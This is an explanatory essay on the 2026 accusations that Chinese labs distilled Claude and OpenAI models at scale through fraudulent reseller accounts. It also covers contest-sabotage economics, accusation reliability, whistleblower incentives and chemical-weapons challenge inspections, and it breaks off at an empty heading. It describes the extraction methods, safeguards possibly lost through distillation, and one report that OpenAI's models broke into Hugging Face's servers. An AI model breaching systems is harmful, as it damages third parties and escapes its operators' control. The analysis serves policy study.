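OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek since early 2025, when the Chinese company released a model that nearly matched the best American ones but had needed far less computing. In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation.

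OpenAI made the memo public while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* complained that American companies such as OpenAI had long made this accusation without explaining it in detail, but said Anthropic had now provided details.

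### Anthropic's counts

On 23 February, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

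One request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but Anthropic argued that tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts show that someone is collecting training data. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer.

To identify the labs, Anthropic compared internet addresses, the technical details attached to each request, and the infrastructure the accounts used. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

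In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its two publications give these numbers of exchanges:

| Developer | February post | September report |
|---|---|---|
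| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

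The September figures cover different periods, so they are not a reliable way to rank the labs. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total, although Tom's Hardware named only DeepSeek in its headline.

In September, Anthropic also made a new kind of accusation, that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing much the same to selected users of coding tools. If the accusations are true, both companies deceived their customers and exposed those customers' data to a foreign company.

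### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond publicly when Anthropic first named them, according to TechInformed. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article relied on an expert, Tian Feng, who said that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later.

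In 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers of a paper in the journal Nature that its R1 model was not trained by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the underlying model had been trained on AI-written text already on the web. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood nevertheless called R1 the product of a distillation attack. He noted that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1, though that is not an admission of distilling ChatGPT.

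The Chinese government replied more forcefully. Its embassy in Washington called the American claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that American companies also distil models and that China would retaliate against any restrictions, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

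The charge of a double standard has some force, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors after downloading pirated copies of their books. But neither that settlement nor distillation's general usefulness explains why anyone would need thousands of accounts under false names.

### What Washington did

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In his memo, he promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, which Lawfare found underwhelming. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. According to TechRadar, its cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic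 had accused in February.

In July, after Moonshot released its powerful new model Kimi K3, Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that distil American models.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The agencies also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, Caixin Global (2026) reported. They recommended ways for AI companies to detect distillation and share information about it, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based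 AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). An advisory carries no penalties, and it is unclear whether the Treasury has since imposed any sanctions.

The agencies named StepFun, which Anthropic's September report does not, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so they did not simply copy Anthropic's list. They may still have relied mostly on logs from several American companies. If so, the advisory adds official authority to the accusers' evidence but little independent evidence. Intelligence from inside the Chinese companies would be much stronger evidence, but it is unclear whether the agencies had any.

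### What the accusers stood to gain

If the allegations are true, competitors were using Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to build cheaper substitutes. That would be reason enough to ban the accounts, but Anthropic could have banned them without telling the public.

Anthropic also openly used its findings to argue for export controls, which limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy and which it has long supported. DeepSeek's success had made people doubt that the controls worked. Anthropic replied that the Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. Just Security cites some outside support for part of this argument, the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American ones with far less computing. But the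 argument depends on how much of the progress came from distillation, which Anthropic cannot measure from its logs.

Anthropic also stood to gain from limits on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. One such model, Kimi K3, rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot made people fear a ban on these models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led a campaign against broad restrictions, and dozens of technology companies signed an open letter, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and others said Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors that threatened its business.

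*A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, described a wider loss of trust. Start-up founders disliked Anthropic's habit of launching products that competed with those of its partners, such as the design company Figma. Researchers were sceptical of its warnings about open-weight models. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, said that public fear "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor".

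Amodei answered on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he instead wanted to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and have all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tested for safety. Masnick retorted in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic only wanted to ban "everything that makes them good".

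Amodei's denial can be accurate and his critics partly right, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors without banning anything. The testing requirement is harder to explain as self-interest because, like SB 53, it would apply to Anthropic too.

OpenAI made similar accusations of distillation but signed Huang's letter, so a company can believe the accusations without wanting to restrict open models. However, its signature is only weak evidence that it opposes restrictions, because Masnick notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had drawn attention. Huang also had a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips.

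### How far the logs go

The full accusation is that somebody abused the accounts, that a particular company was behind the abuse, that the company trained a model on the answers, and that the resulting model is dangerous. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the abuse happened and, if it did, 90% sure that Anthropic named the right company. If Anthropic was right, she gives an 80% chance that the company trained on the answers, and if it did, a 40% chance that the resulting model is dangerous. Although she finds each of the first three claims likely, she should give the whole accusation a probability of only about 27%.

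Anthropic's logs are good evidence of abuse, because the company can see false identities, stolen payment cards and thousands of accounts that send nearly the same prompt. The number of exchanges is less certain, because resellers mix in other customers' requests. Chinese engineers may also break Anthropic's rules just to get help with ordinary programming. A lab comparing its model with Claude will also send many repetitive prompts, although it would have less reason to ask for the hidden reasoning behind each answer.

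Logs can also help identify the company, but Anthropic needs outside information to connect an account to an employer. Mistakes are more likely when companies use the same resellers, and Anthropic says some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Google and xAI have made similar accusations. These would strongly corroborate Anthropic's if each company had identified the culprits separately, but Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, so two companies may be relying on one identification.

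Anthropic published its conclusions about the labs' identities but little of the underlying evidence. In the same September report, it listed web domains and a network address that other companies could look up for a dating-app scam, but it gave no such list for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, since the details could help the labs avoid detection and might expose people whose identities the resellers had stolen. An independent examiner could still inspect the logs in confidence. The claim about Moonshot's customers is even easier to check, because it can be done without Moonshot's cooperation. If a customer saved a long answer from Kimi that matches, word for word, one that Claude produced moments earlier, the match would be very strong evidence of forwarding.

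Training is much harder to prove from outside, because an exchange looks the same in Anthropic's logs whether the recipient trains on it, studies it or throws it away. Anthropic said only that Zhipu had "likely" used Claude's outputs in training, but it stated as fact that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen model. It did not explain why it was more certain about Alibaba.

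In some cases, the accused developer may have left the missing evidence in the accuser's logs. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could have read the training instructions, but it still would not know whether the model SenseTime eventually released came from those runs. To find out, it would need SenseTime's training data and internal records. A resemblance between two models is not enough, because a model can pick up another's phrases from the web, as DeepSeek said of R1.

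The American agencies went further than Anthropic and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. CyberScoop reports that the agencies inferred this from the scale of the distillation. But the number of answers a company collects does not show how much those answers improved its model. Caixin Global reports that the companies extracted billions of *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model processes and generates. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, but the later stages of training use far fewer, and good examples of reasoning can matter a great deal in those stages.

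The claim that distilled models are dangerous depends least on the logs. In February Anthropic predicted that such models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In September it added that, in its own research, a distilled model could help with these even when the collected exchanges contained little about them. An independent laboratory can download Kimi K3 and test it without asking Anthropic or Moonshot. To find out whether distillation made the model more dangerous, the laboratory would also need a version trained without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could readily provide.

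Weaker safeguards can also be useful. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model in responding to the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked those attempts, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Anthropic can justify banning Zhipu's accounts by showing that they were fraudulent, but a government that wants to keep Americans from using GLM on the grounds that it is dangerous should have test results for GLM.

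## Economic models and experiments on accusing a competitor

Most of the companies in these disputes accused a competitor that was ahead of them or catching up. Economists explain such behaviour with models of *contests*, in which people spend money or effort to win a prize and can't recover what they spent if they lose. Promotions, elections and patent races are all contests. Contestants can improve their chances by doing better or by making their competitors do worse. Economists call the second method *sabotage*.

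The term "sabotage" also covers honest accusations. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of this research, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) give the example of the soup maker Progresso, whose advertisements pointed out that its competitor Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, and Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4% to 5%. They also note that exposing a politician's lies is sabotage that benefits voters. These models therefore help to predict when a company will want to accuse a competitor, but not whether the accusation is true.

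### Why a bigger prize leads to more sabotage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied employees whose rewards depend on how they compare with each other. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, set out a model that largely follows his. Let W₁ be the winner's pay and W₂ the loser's. An employee chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s. These affect the probability of winning, P, and the employee's personal cost, C. The employee's best choice satisfies two conditions:

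(W₁ − W₂) × ∂P/∂e = ∂C/∂e

(W₁ − W₂) × ∂P/∂s = ∂C/∂s

Here ∂P/∂s is how much a little more sabotage raises the employee's chance of winning, and ∂C/∂s is how much it raises the employee's cost. The employee adds sabotage until the pay gap times the extra chance of winning no longer exceeds the extra cost. The employee chooses effort the same way, so an employer who widens the pay gap gets more effort and more sabotage.

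In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) worked out a numerical example in which three workers compete for one higher prize. Each unit of sabotage lowers each competitor's output by one unit. A worker pays e²/70 for e units of effort and s²/20 for s units of sabotage, and luck adds or removes up to 60 units of output. If all three are selfish and calculate correctly, each chooses effort equal to 7/24 of the pay gap between winner and losers, and sabotage equal to 1/12 of it. With a gap of 60, each worker chooses 17.5 units of effort and 5 of sabotage. With a gap of 120, each exerts 35 units of effort but loses 20 units of output to the other two's sabotage, leaving an average output of 15.

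They then tested the prediction on 336 students, who played in groups of one employer and three workers for 30 rounds. Effort and sabotage both rose with the pay gap. Students sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the words "employer", "employee" and "sabotage" than when students only had to choose two numbers. People may find it easier to harm a competitor if they can describe the harm as something else, as Larry Ellison did when he called Oracle's operation investigative reporting.

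Lazear proposed narrowing the pay gap, although this also weakens the incentive to work. Nobody can set the prize for building the best AI model, but a regulator can reduce what a developer gains from an accusation, for instance by keeping it confidential, or increase the penalty for a false one.

In a contest with three or more competitors, each usually gains most by attacking the strongest rival, since weakening the others achieves little if the strongest still wins. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments in which players who led before the final round suffered the most sabotage, and in which expecting this made players work less hard early on. The number of accusations against an AI developer may therefore partly reflect how well it is doing.

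Sabotage can occur without a prize. In another experiment in the survey, students received a fixed wage whatever they produced, but some of them learned how they ranked and could spend resources to impair the others' performance, and some did. A public ranking of AI developers by safety might similarly lead companies that care about their position to sabotage rivals.

### When competitors rate each other's work

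An accusation usually changes what other people believe about a competitor's work without changing the work itself. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment on this kind of sabotage, in which 160 students, in groups of eight, printed letters and addressed envelopes by hand for 30 minutes. Each student then counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated the quality of one of them from 0 to 1. The researchers also hired a postal worker as a neutral judge to count and rate all the envelopes.

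Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest adjusted output in their group. In half of the bonus groups only a supervisor's assessment counted, while in the other half the students' assessments of each other counted too. The averages per student were:

| | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
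|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, students' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their ratings could affect the bonus, students credited each other with about 21% less output than the postal worker did. They also produced less than students who had no bonus to compete for. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lower output to discouragement, because only 60% of these students expected the others to report their output correctly, and those who expected dishonesty produced less. But the students were asked about these expectations at the end of the session, so some may have been excusing a poor performance.

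Few students lied as much as they could have. A student who cared only about money would have reported that everyone else had produced nothing, but only nine reports did this. Students were more willing to mark down quality, which is partly a matter of opinion, than to understate the count. They were also harder on competitors who had outperformed them, and typically reported a competitor's lead of four envelopes as three.

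This suggests that a competitor's accusation deserves more trust if it is about something countable. A developer that would never falsely claim that a rival skipped a test might quite easily persuade itself that the rival's test was inadequate, and so might not be lying when it says so. Students competing for the bonus rated each other almost one envelope too low even when only the supervisor's assessment affected pay and they gained nothing by it. That difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so it is weak evidence that competition alone makes people harsher judges.

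*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports similar behaviour among people who reviewed each other's pictures. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they also scored three pictures by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. In some sessions every accepted picture earned a fixed sum, while in others the successful artists shared the reward. One of the researchers explains the design in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation).

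Sharing the reward made the pictures more varied and innovative, but it also made the reviews less fair. Some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures that competed with their own for the same exhibition, and reviewers agreed with each other less. The researchers also collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from 620 outsiders. By these ratings, the stricter reviewers did not select better pictures on average, because they also rejected more of the good ones.

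Hiding the artists' names could not prevent this, because a reviewer only needed to know that a picture was competing with her own. The same problem would arise if an AI developer judged anonymised safety reports.

Neither experiment penalised unfair ratings, whereas a company that falsely accuses a competitor may face a lawsuit. However, the students who rated each other's envelopes were competing for only $25.

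### How often an accusation is right

Suppose AI developers release 1,000 models, and 10% of the releases break a safety commitment. A rival reports 60% of the breaches and falsely accuses the developer in 20% of the other releases. It makes 60 true accusations about the 100 breaches and 180 false ones about the other 900 releases, so only 25% of its 240 accusations are true.

This share is low because there are nine times as many innocent releases as guilty ones, even though the rival is three times as likely to accuse a guilty developer as an innocent one. If the rival accused innocent developers only 2% of the time, it would make 18 false accusations, and about 77% of its accusations would be true. An investigator would then find the same 60 breaches by examining 78 accusations instead of 240.

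Making the rival more alert would help much less. If it reported 90% of real breaches but still accused 20% of innocent developers, only a third of its accusations would be correct.

If a second company investigates separately and is as reliable as the original rival, both will accuse a guilty developer 36% of the time and an innocent one 4% of the time. They will make the same accusation correctly in 36 cases and falsely in another 36, so the probability that an accusation is true rises from 25% when one company makes it to 50% when both do.

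But the second company may have heard the same rumour. Suppose that, once the rival has made an accusation, the second company repeats it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Both companies would then make the same accusation in 54 true cases and 144 false ones, so the probability that it is true rises only to 27%.

| Accusation comes from | True accusations | False accusations | Share that are true |
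|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, accuses 20% of innocent developers | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| One rival, accuses 2% of innocent developers | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Two separate sources, each at 20% | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Two companies that heard the same rumour | 54 | 144 | 27% |

A rival's silence is also informative, but it doesn't clear a developer. With the original figures, 760 releases draw no accusation, and 40 of those (about 5%) still involve a breach.

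All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 30% of releases broke a commitment, the original rival would be right 56% of the time. (Advertising regulators and fraud prosecutors can at least observe how often complaints succeed.)

### When the parties hold evidence

A biased accuser does less damage if it can withhold evidence but not falsify it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information.

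They found that competition may be unnecessary if the person deciding is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what each party wants. For example, a regulator who knows that developer A records every test can ask for the record of a particular one. If A had run that test, it would want to show the record, so a refusal suggests that there isn't one. A regulator who doesn't know what records exist can't draw this conclusion. Competition is not generally enough to help an uninformed or unsophisticated regulator, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

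According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full disclosure in this theory requires that at least one party want the truth known, whatever it is. A dispute between developer A and its main competitor and accuser, developer B, seems to meet this condition, because A wants everyone to know if it ran the test, and B wants everyone to know if A didn't. But B also needs evidence, and it usually has no access to A's test records.

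The condition also fails if both developers skipped the test. B would want A to get in trouble, but not if the regulator then asked for B's records too. If every developer in an industry skips the same test, there might be no accusations about it.

### Amnesty as a weapon

Competition authorities have a similar problem with *cartels*, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. All the members are guilty, so none wants to report the cartel. Many authorities therefore offer amnesty to the first member that confesses and gives evidence against the others.

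A company may confess to a cartel because it fears that another member will confess first. Ellis and Wilson (2001), in *Cartels, Price-Fixing, and Corporate Leniency Policy*, pointed out that it may also confess because the penalties weaken its competitors. Suppose company A expects to earn another $30 million from a cartel with company B. If A confesses, it loses that money but pays no fine, while B's penalties force it to cancel a new factory. If the cancellation raises A's profits by $40 million, A gains by confessing even if nobody would otherwise have discovered the cartel.

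They also argued that amnesty can strengthen the cartels that survive. If a member secretly undercuts the agreed price, the others can punish it by confessing to the authorities, and this threat helps enforce the agreement.

A regulator could offer similar terms to the first AI developer that admitted skipping a test and proved that others had skipped it too. This would give at least one guilty company a reason to come forward. Its admission would be fairly credible, since companies rarely invent their own offences, but it would still have a strong reason to exaggerate what its competitors did. The amnesty should therefore depend on evidence that the regulator can check. It should also exclude any company that persuaded the others to skip the test, because otherwise a developer could lead its rivals into an offence and then report them.

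### Rewards and penalties

Insiders often have more to lose than companies, and paying for useful reports is one way to compensate them. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, possibly similar to the 10% to 30% that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays. But rewards for true reports also tempt people to make false ones. Givati's *A Theory of Whistle-Blower Rewards* (2016) considers how large the reward should be, given this risk and what people stand to lose by reporting. Beri and Baker object that such models explain little about why people report, although the best policy depends on their reasons.

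In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) model whistleblower rewards with penalties for lying and courts that sometimes make mistakes. They conclude that whistleblowers need larger rewards where retaliation is severe, and that larger rewards require tougher penalties for false reports. This combination works only if the courts are accurate enough.

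The penalty needed to deter false accusations depends heavily on how often courts recognise deliberate lies. Suppose B can win $2 million of business with a false accusation against a competitor before anyone disproves it. If the courts recognise 40% of such lies, a penalty of more than $5 million makes lying unprofitable on average. If they recognise only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

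Suppose the courts also mistake 5% of honest reports for lies. An honest accuser would then lose an average of $250,000 if the penalty is $5 million, or $1 million if it is $20 million. A large company might accept that risk, but an engineer almost certainly wouldn't, so it would be a mistake to threaten both with the same penalty.

Penalties can also raise the share of accusations that are correct while leaving more breaches hidden. If heavy penalties in the 1,000-release example cut the rate of false accusations from 20% to 2% but also deterred half of the honest accusations, there would be 30 true accusations and 18 false ones. About 63% of accusations would be correct, up from 25%, but half of the breaches that the rival used to report would stay hidden.

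Rewards are also much harder to justify for competitors than for insiders. B already profits if A loses customers, while an engineer at A who reports it may lose her job. Paying B would mostly strengthen an incentive that is already strong enough.

### Acting on a report without exposing its source

An engineer who can't prove her claim may stay silent even if she expects a regulator to believe her. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an organisation that threatens to retaliate against likely informants if the authorities intervene. If a regulator inspects A only after receiving a report, A can infer from an inspection that somebody talked. If only three people knew about the skipped test, A can easily list the suspects.

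Their solution is to make the response depend less on the reports. Suppose a regulator receives reports about 100 of 1,000 releases. It inspects all 100, and also picks 270 of the other 900 at random. A developer that faces an inspection then knows only that there is a 27% chance (100 of 370) that somebody reported it. This protects the engineer but requires 270 more inspections, though some of them will find breaches that nobody reported.

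The model also implies that a fall in complaints is not necessarily progress. Developers may be behaving better, or they may have become better at frightening their employees. The random inspections can help to show which has happened, because they detect breaches where nobody complained.

Random inspections would do less to hide the source of a complaint if it came from B than if it came from one of A's employees. Leading AI developers have few serious competitors, so A would probably suspect B whatever the regulator did. A also has fewer ways to punish B than to punish its own employees, though it can respond by filing a complaint against B.

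### Developers that punish unsafe rivals

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a technology race in which competitors can punish each other for unsafe behaviour. In each round, a developer chooses whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and over time developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

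A developer that follows the precautions can punish an unsafe opponent by slowing it down, but this also slows the developer itself, much as a complaint takes up both companies' time. The researchers found that such punishment can make developers safer when the risk of disaster is high. But when the risk is low enough that moving fast would be better for society, punishment can hold back useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers by speeding them up avoided this problem in several scenarios they studied.

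The model leaves out the main difficulty with accusations. In it, safe developers punish unsafe ones after seeing what they did, and don't attack innocent developers by mistake or for profit. If the punisher were instead the rival that is right only 25% of the time, three-quarters of its punishments would slow down an innocent developer. A safe developer would then have less reason to take precautions, since they would no longer protect it from punishment.

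### A few companies that compete for years

The basic logic of Lazear's model applies to AI developers whenever customers and investors strongly favour the leader. However, more than one AI developer can succeed. If B's complaint costs A $2 million in profit and A's four competitors, including B, share that profit equally, B receives only $500,000 but bears the whole cost of complaining. If B were A's only competitor, it would receive the full $2 million. A market with several strong developers may therefore produce fewer complaints, including fewer true ones, than a market with two.

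The Bayesian example assumes that sources are independent, which is unlikely in a close-knit industry. It also treats each accusation as an isolated event, but a regulator can record how each developer's earlier accusations turned out. A developer that expects to need the regulator's trust again therefore has a reason to avoid unfounded accusations. The students who rated envelopes had no such reputation to protect, because the experiment lasted only one session.

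Repeated competition alone doesn't stop sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch kept the same students together for all 30 rounds, and they still sabotaged each other, but they saw only the results of each round and could not be sure who had sabotaged whom. A company that identifies its accuser can retaliate, and fear of retaliation deters honest accusations as well as false ones.

Suppose developers A and B both break rules, and each knows about the other's breaches. B could gain $3 million by reporting A, but A would then report B, which would cost B $1 million a year. If B expects the rivalry to last more than three years, it does better to keep quiet (ignoring interest). If B plans to sell shares next month and cares mainly about the price, it may report A now. Regular random inspections would weaken this truce, because A's silence is worth less to B if an inspector may find B's breaches anyway.

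## How arms inspectors treat accusations from an adversary

Governments that agree to give up a weapon sometimes have reasons to accuse each other falsely, as rival AI developers do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that governments have declared, but a government secretly making nerve agent probably wouldn't declare the factory. The treaty therefore lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

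### How a state demands an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, only a member state can demand an investigation. The OPCW's director-general reminded members in October 2025 that his staff cannot start one themselves (OPCW, 2025). The inspectors therefore depend on accusations from governments, including hostile ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the accuser to name the country, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. The accuser must also say which rules it thinks the country has broken, how, and what information led it to think so. It can withhold the exact location at first, because the accused country is entitled to only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.

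*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop of 28 experts, who noted that the treaty sets no standard of evidence for an accusation and does not make the accuser reveal its sources. They expected anything a government told the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to leak, so they thought an accuser would prefer to cite press reports where it could.

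The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them support it, abstain or are absent.

No inspector may come from the accusing country or the accused country. The accuser may ask to send an observer, and if the accused country refuses, the final report must record the refusal. In a British practice inspection, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. His hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something.

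The accused country cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under a procedure called *managed access*, it may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to testing for certain listed substances. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent. The inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement to show that it had tested its model for biological-weapons risks without revealing how the model works.

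This schedule would work less well for inspecting AI developers. The accused country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, which gives it about five days in all. Some arms-control experts consider this tolerable because traces of chemical agents survive even thorough cleaning. But a developer could alter a test log in minutes, so an inspector would need a copy made before the accusation.

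Afterwards the council considers whether the country broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The only penalty for abuse that Article IX mentions is that the accuser may have to pay some of the costs, which is a small expense for a government that wanted to embarrass an enemy.

### Why nobody has demanded one

Mathews, in *The First Review Conference of the CWC*, recalled that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four challenge inspection requests a year. No state is known to have made one since the treaty took effect.

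Treaty members have suspected each other of violations without requesting inspections. At a 2003 conference of treaty members, the United States said it believed that Iran already had stockpiles of blister, blood and choking agents. Iran denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty, but neither government asked for an inspection.

In another chapter of the same book, Asada suggested several reasons for the American reluctance. If inspectors went to the wrong building and found nothing, the public would probably conclude that Iran was innocent, and Washington would find it harder to justify acting alone. A request might also reveal American intelligence sources and damage relations with the country concerned. Iran could also retaliate by requesting its own inspection of the United States. That would be especially awkward because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse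 an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives him no such right.

John Bolton, then the senior American arms-control official, offered a different explanation in an interview with Arms Control Today, reported in *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. He called the OPCW "a very troubled organization". His government was hardly neutral, since it led the campaign that removed the OPCW's director-general a few months later.

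A more favourable explanation is that a member can privately ask another to explain itself and is entitled to an answer within ten days. Mathews noted that several governments had settled concerns through the treaty's clarification procedures. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations, though nobody would have seen this happen. But neither point explains why a government would accuse another in front of all the members and then not request an inspection. In the American case, the fear that an inspection would find nothing or provoke retaliation seems a more convincing explanation.

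Disuse has also made challenge inspections harder to request. Tucker's experts thought one or two a year would be healthy, but after five years without any, a request had come to look like a serious political attack. Britain wanted to make the inspections more routine, but India objected that entering another's house should not be a casual activity.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. Perhaps they didn't because they had already decided Syria was guilty. A government that has already decided this has little to gain from an inspector's report and may be harmed by it.

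An accuser with its own evidence can avoid the problem of access. In May 2024 the OPCW found that Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other were both "insufficiently substantiated" (Kyiv Independent, *Watchdog*). Ukraine then asked it to examine evidence from the battlefield. According to FDD (2025), which is strongly critical of Russia, the OPCW analysed samples and confirmed in three reports that someone had used riot-control agents against Ukrainian positions. The treaty forbids their use in war. The reports apparently did not settle who was responsible, since the UK was still asking the OPCW to identify the culprits in November 2026 (*Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

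A lack of money may now also hinder challenge inspections. The OPCW reports to its members on whether it could carry one out, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). But the Russian state news agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that the organisation planned to pause its operational activities from 1 December 2026 because members had not paid about a quarter of that year's budget.

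### When the default is not to inspect

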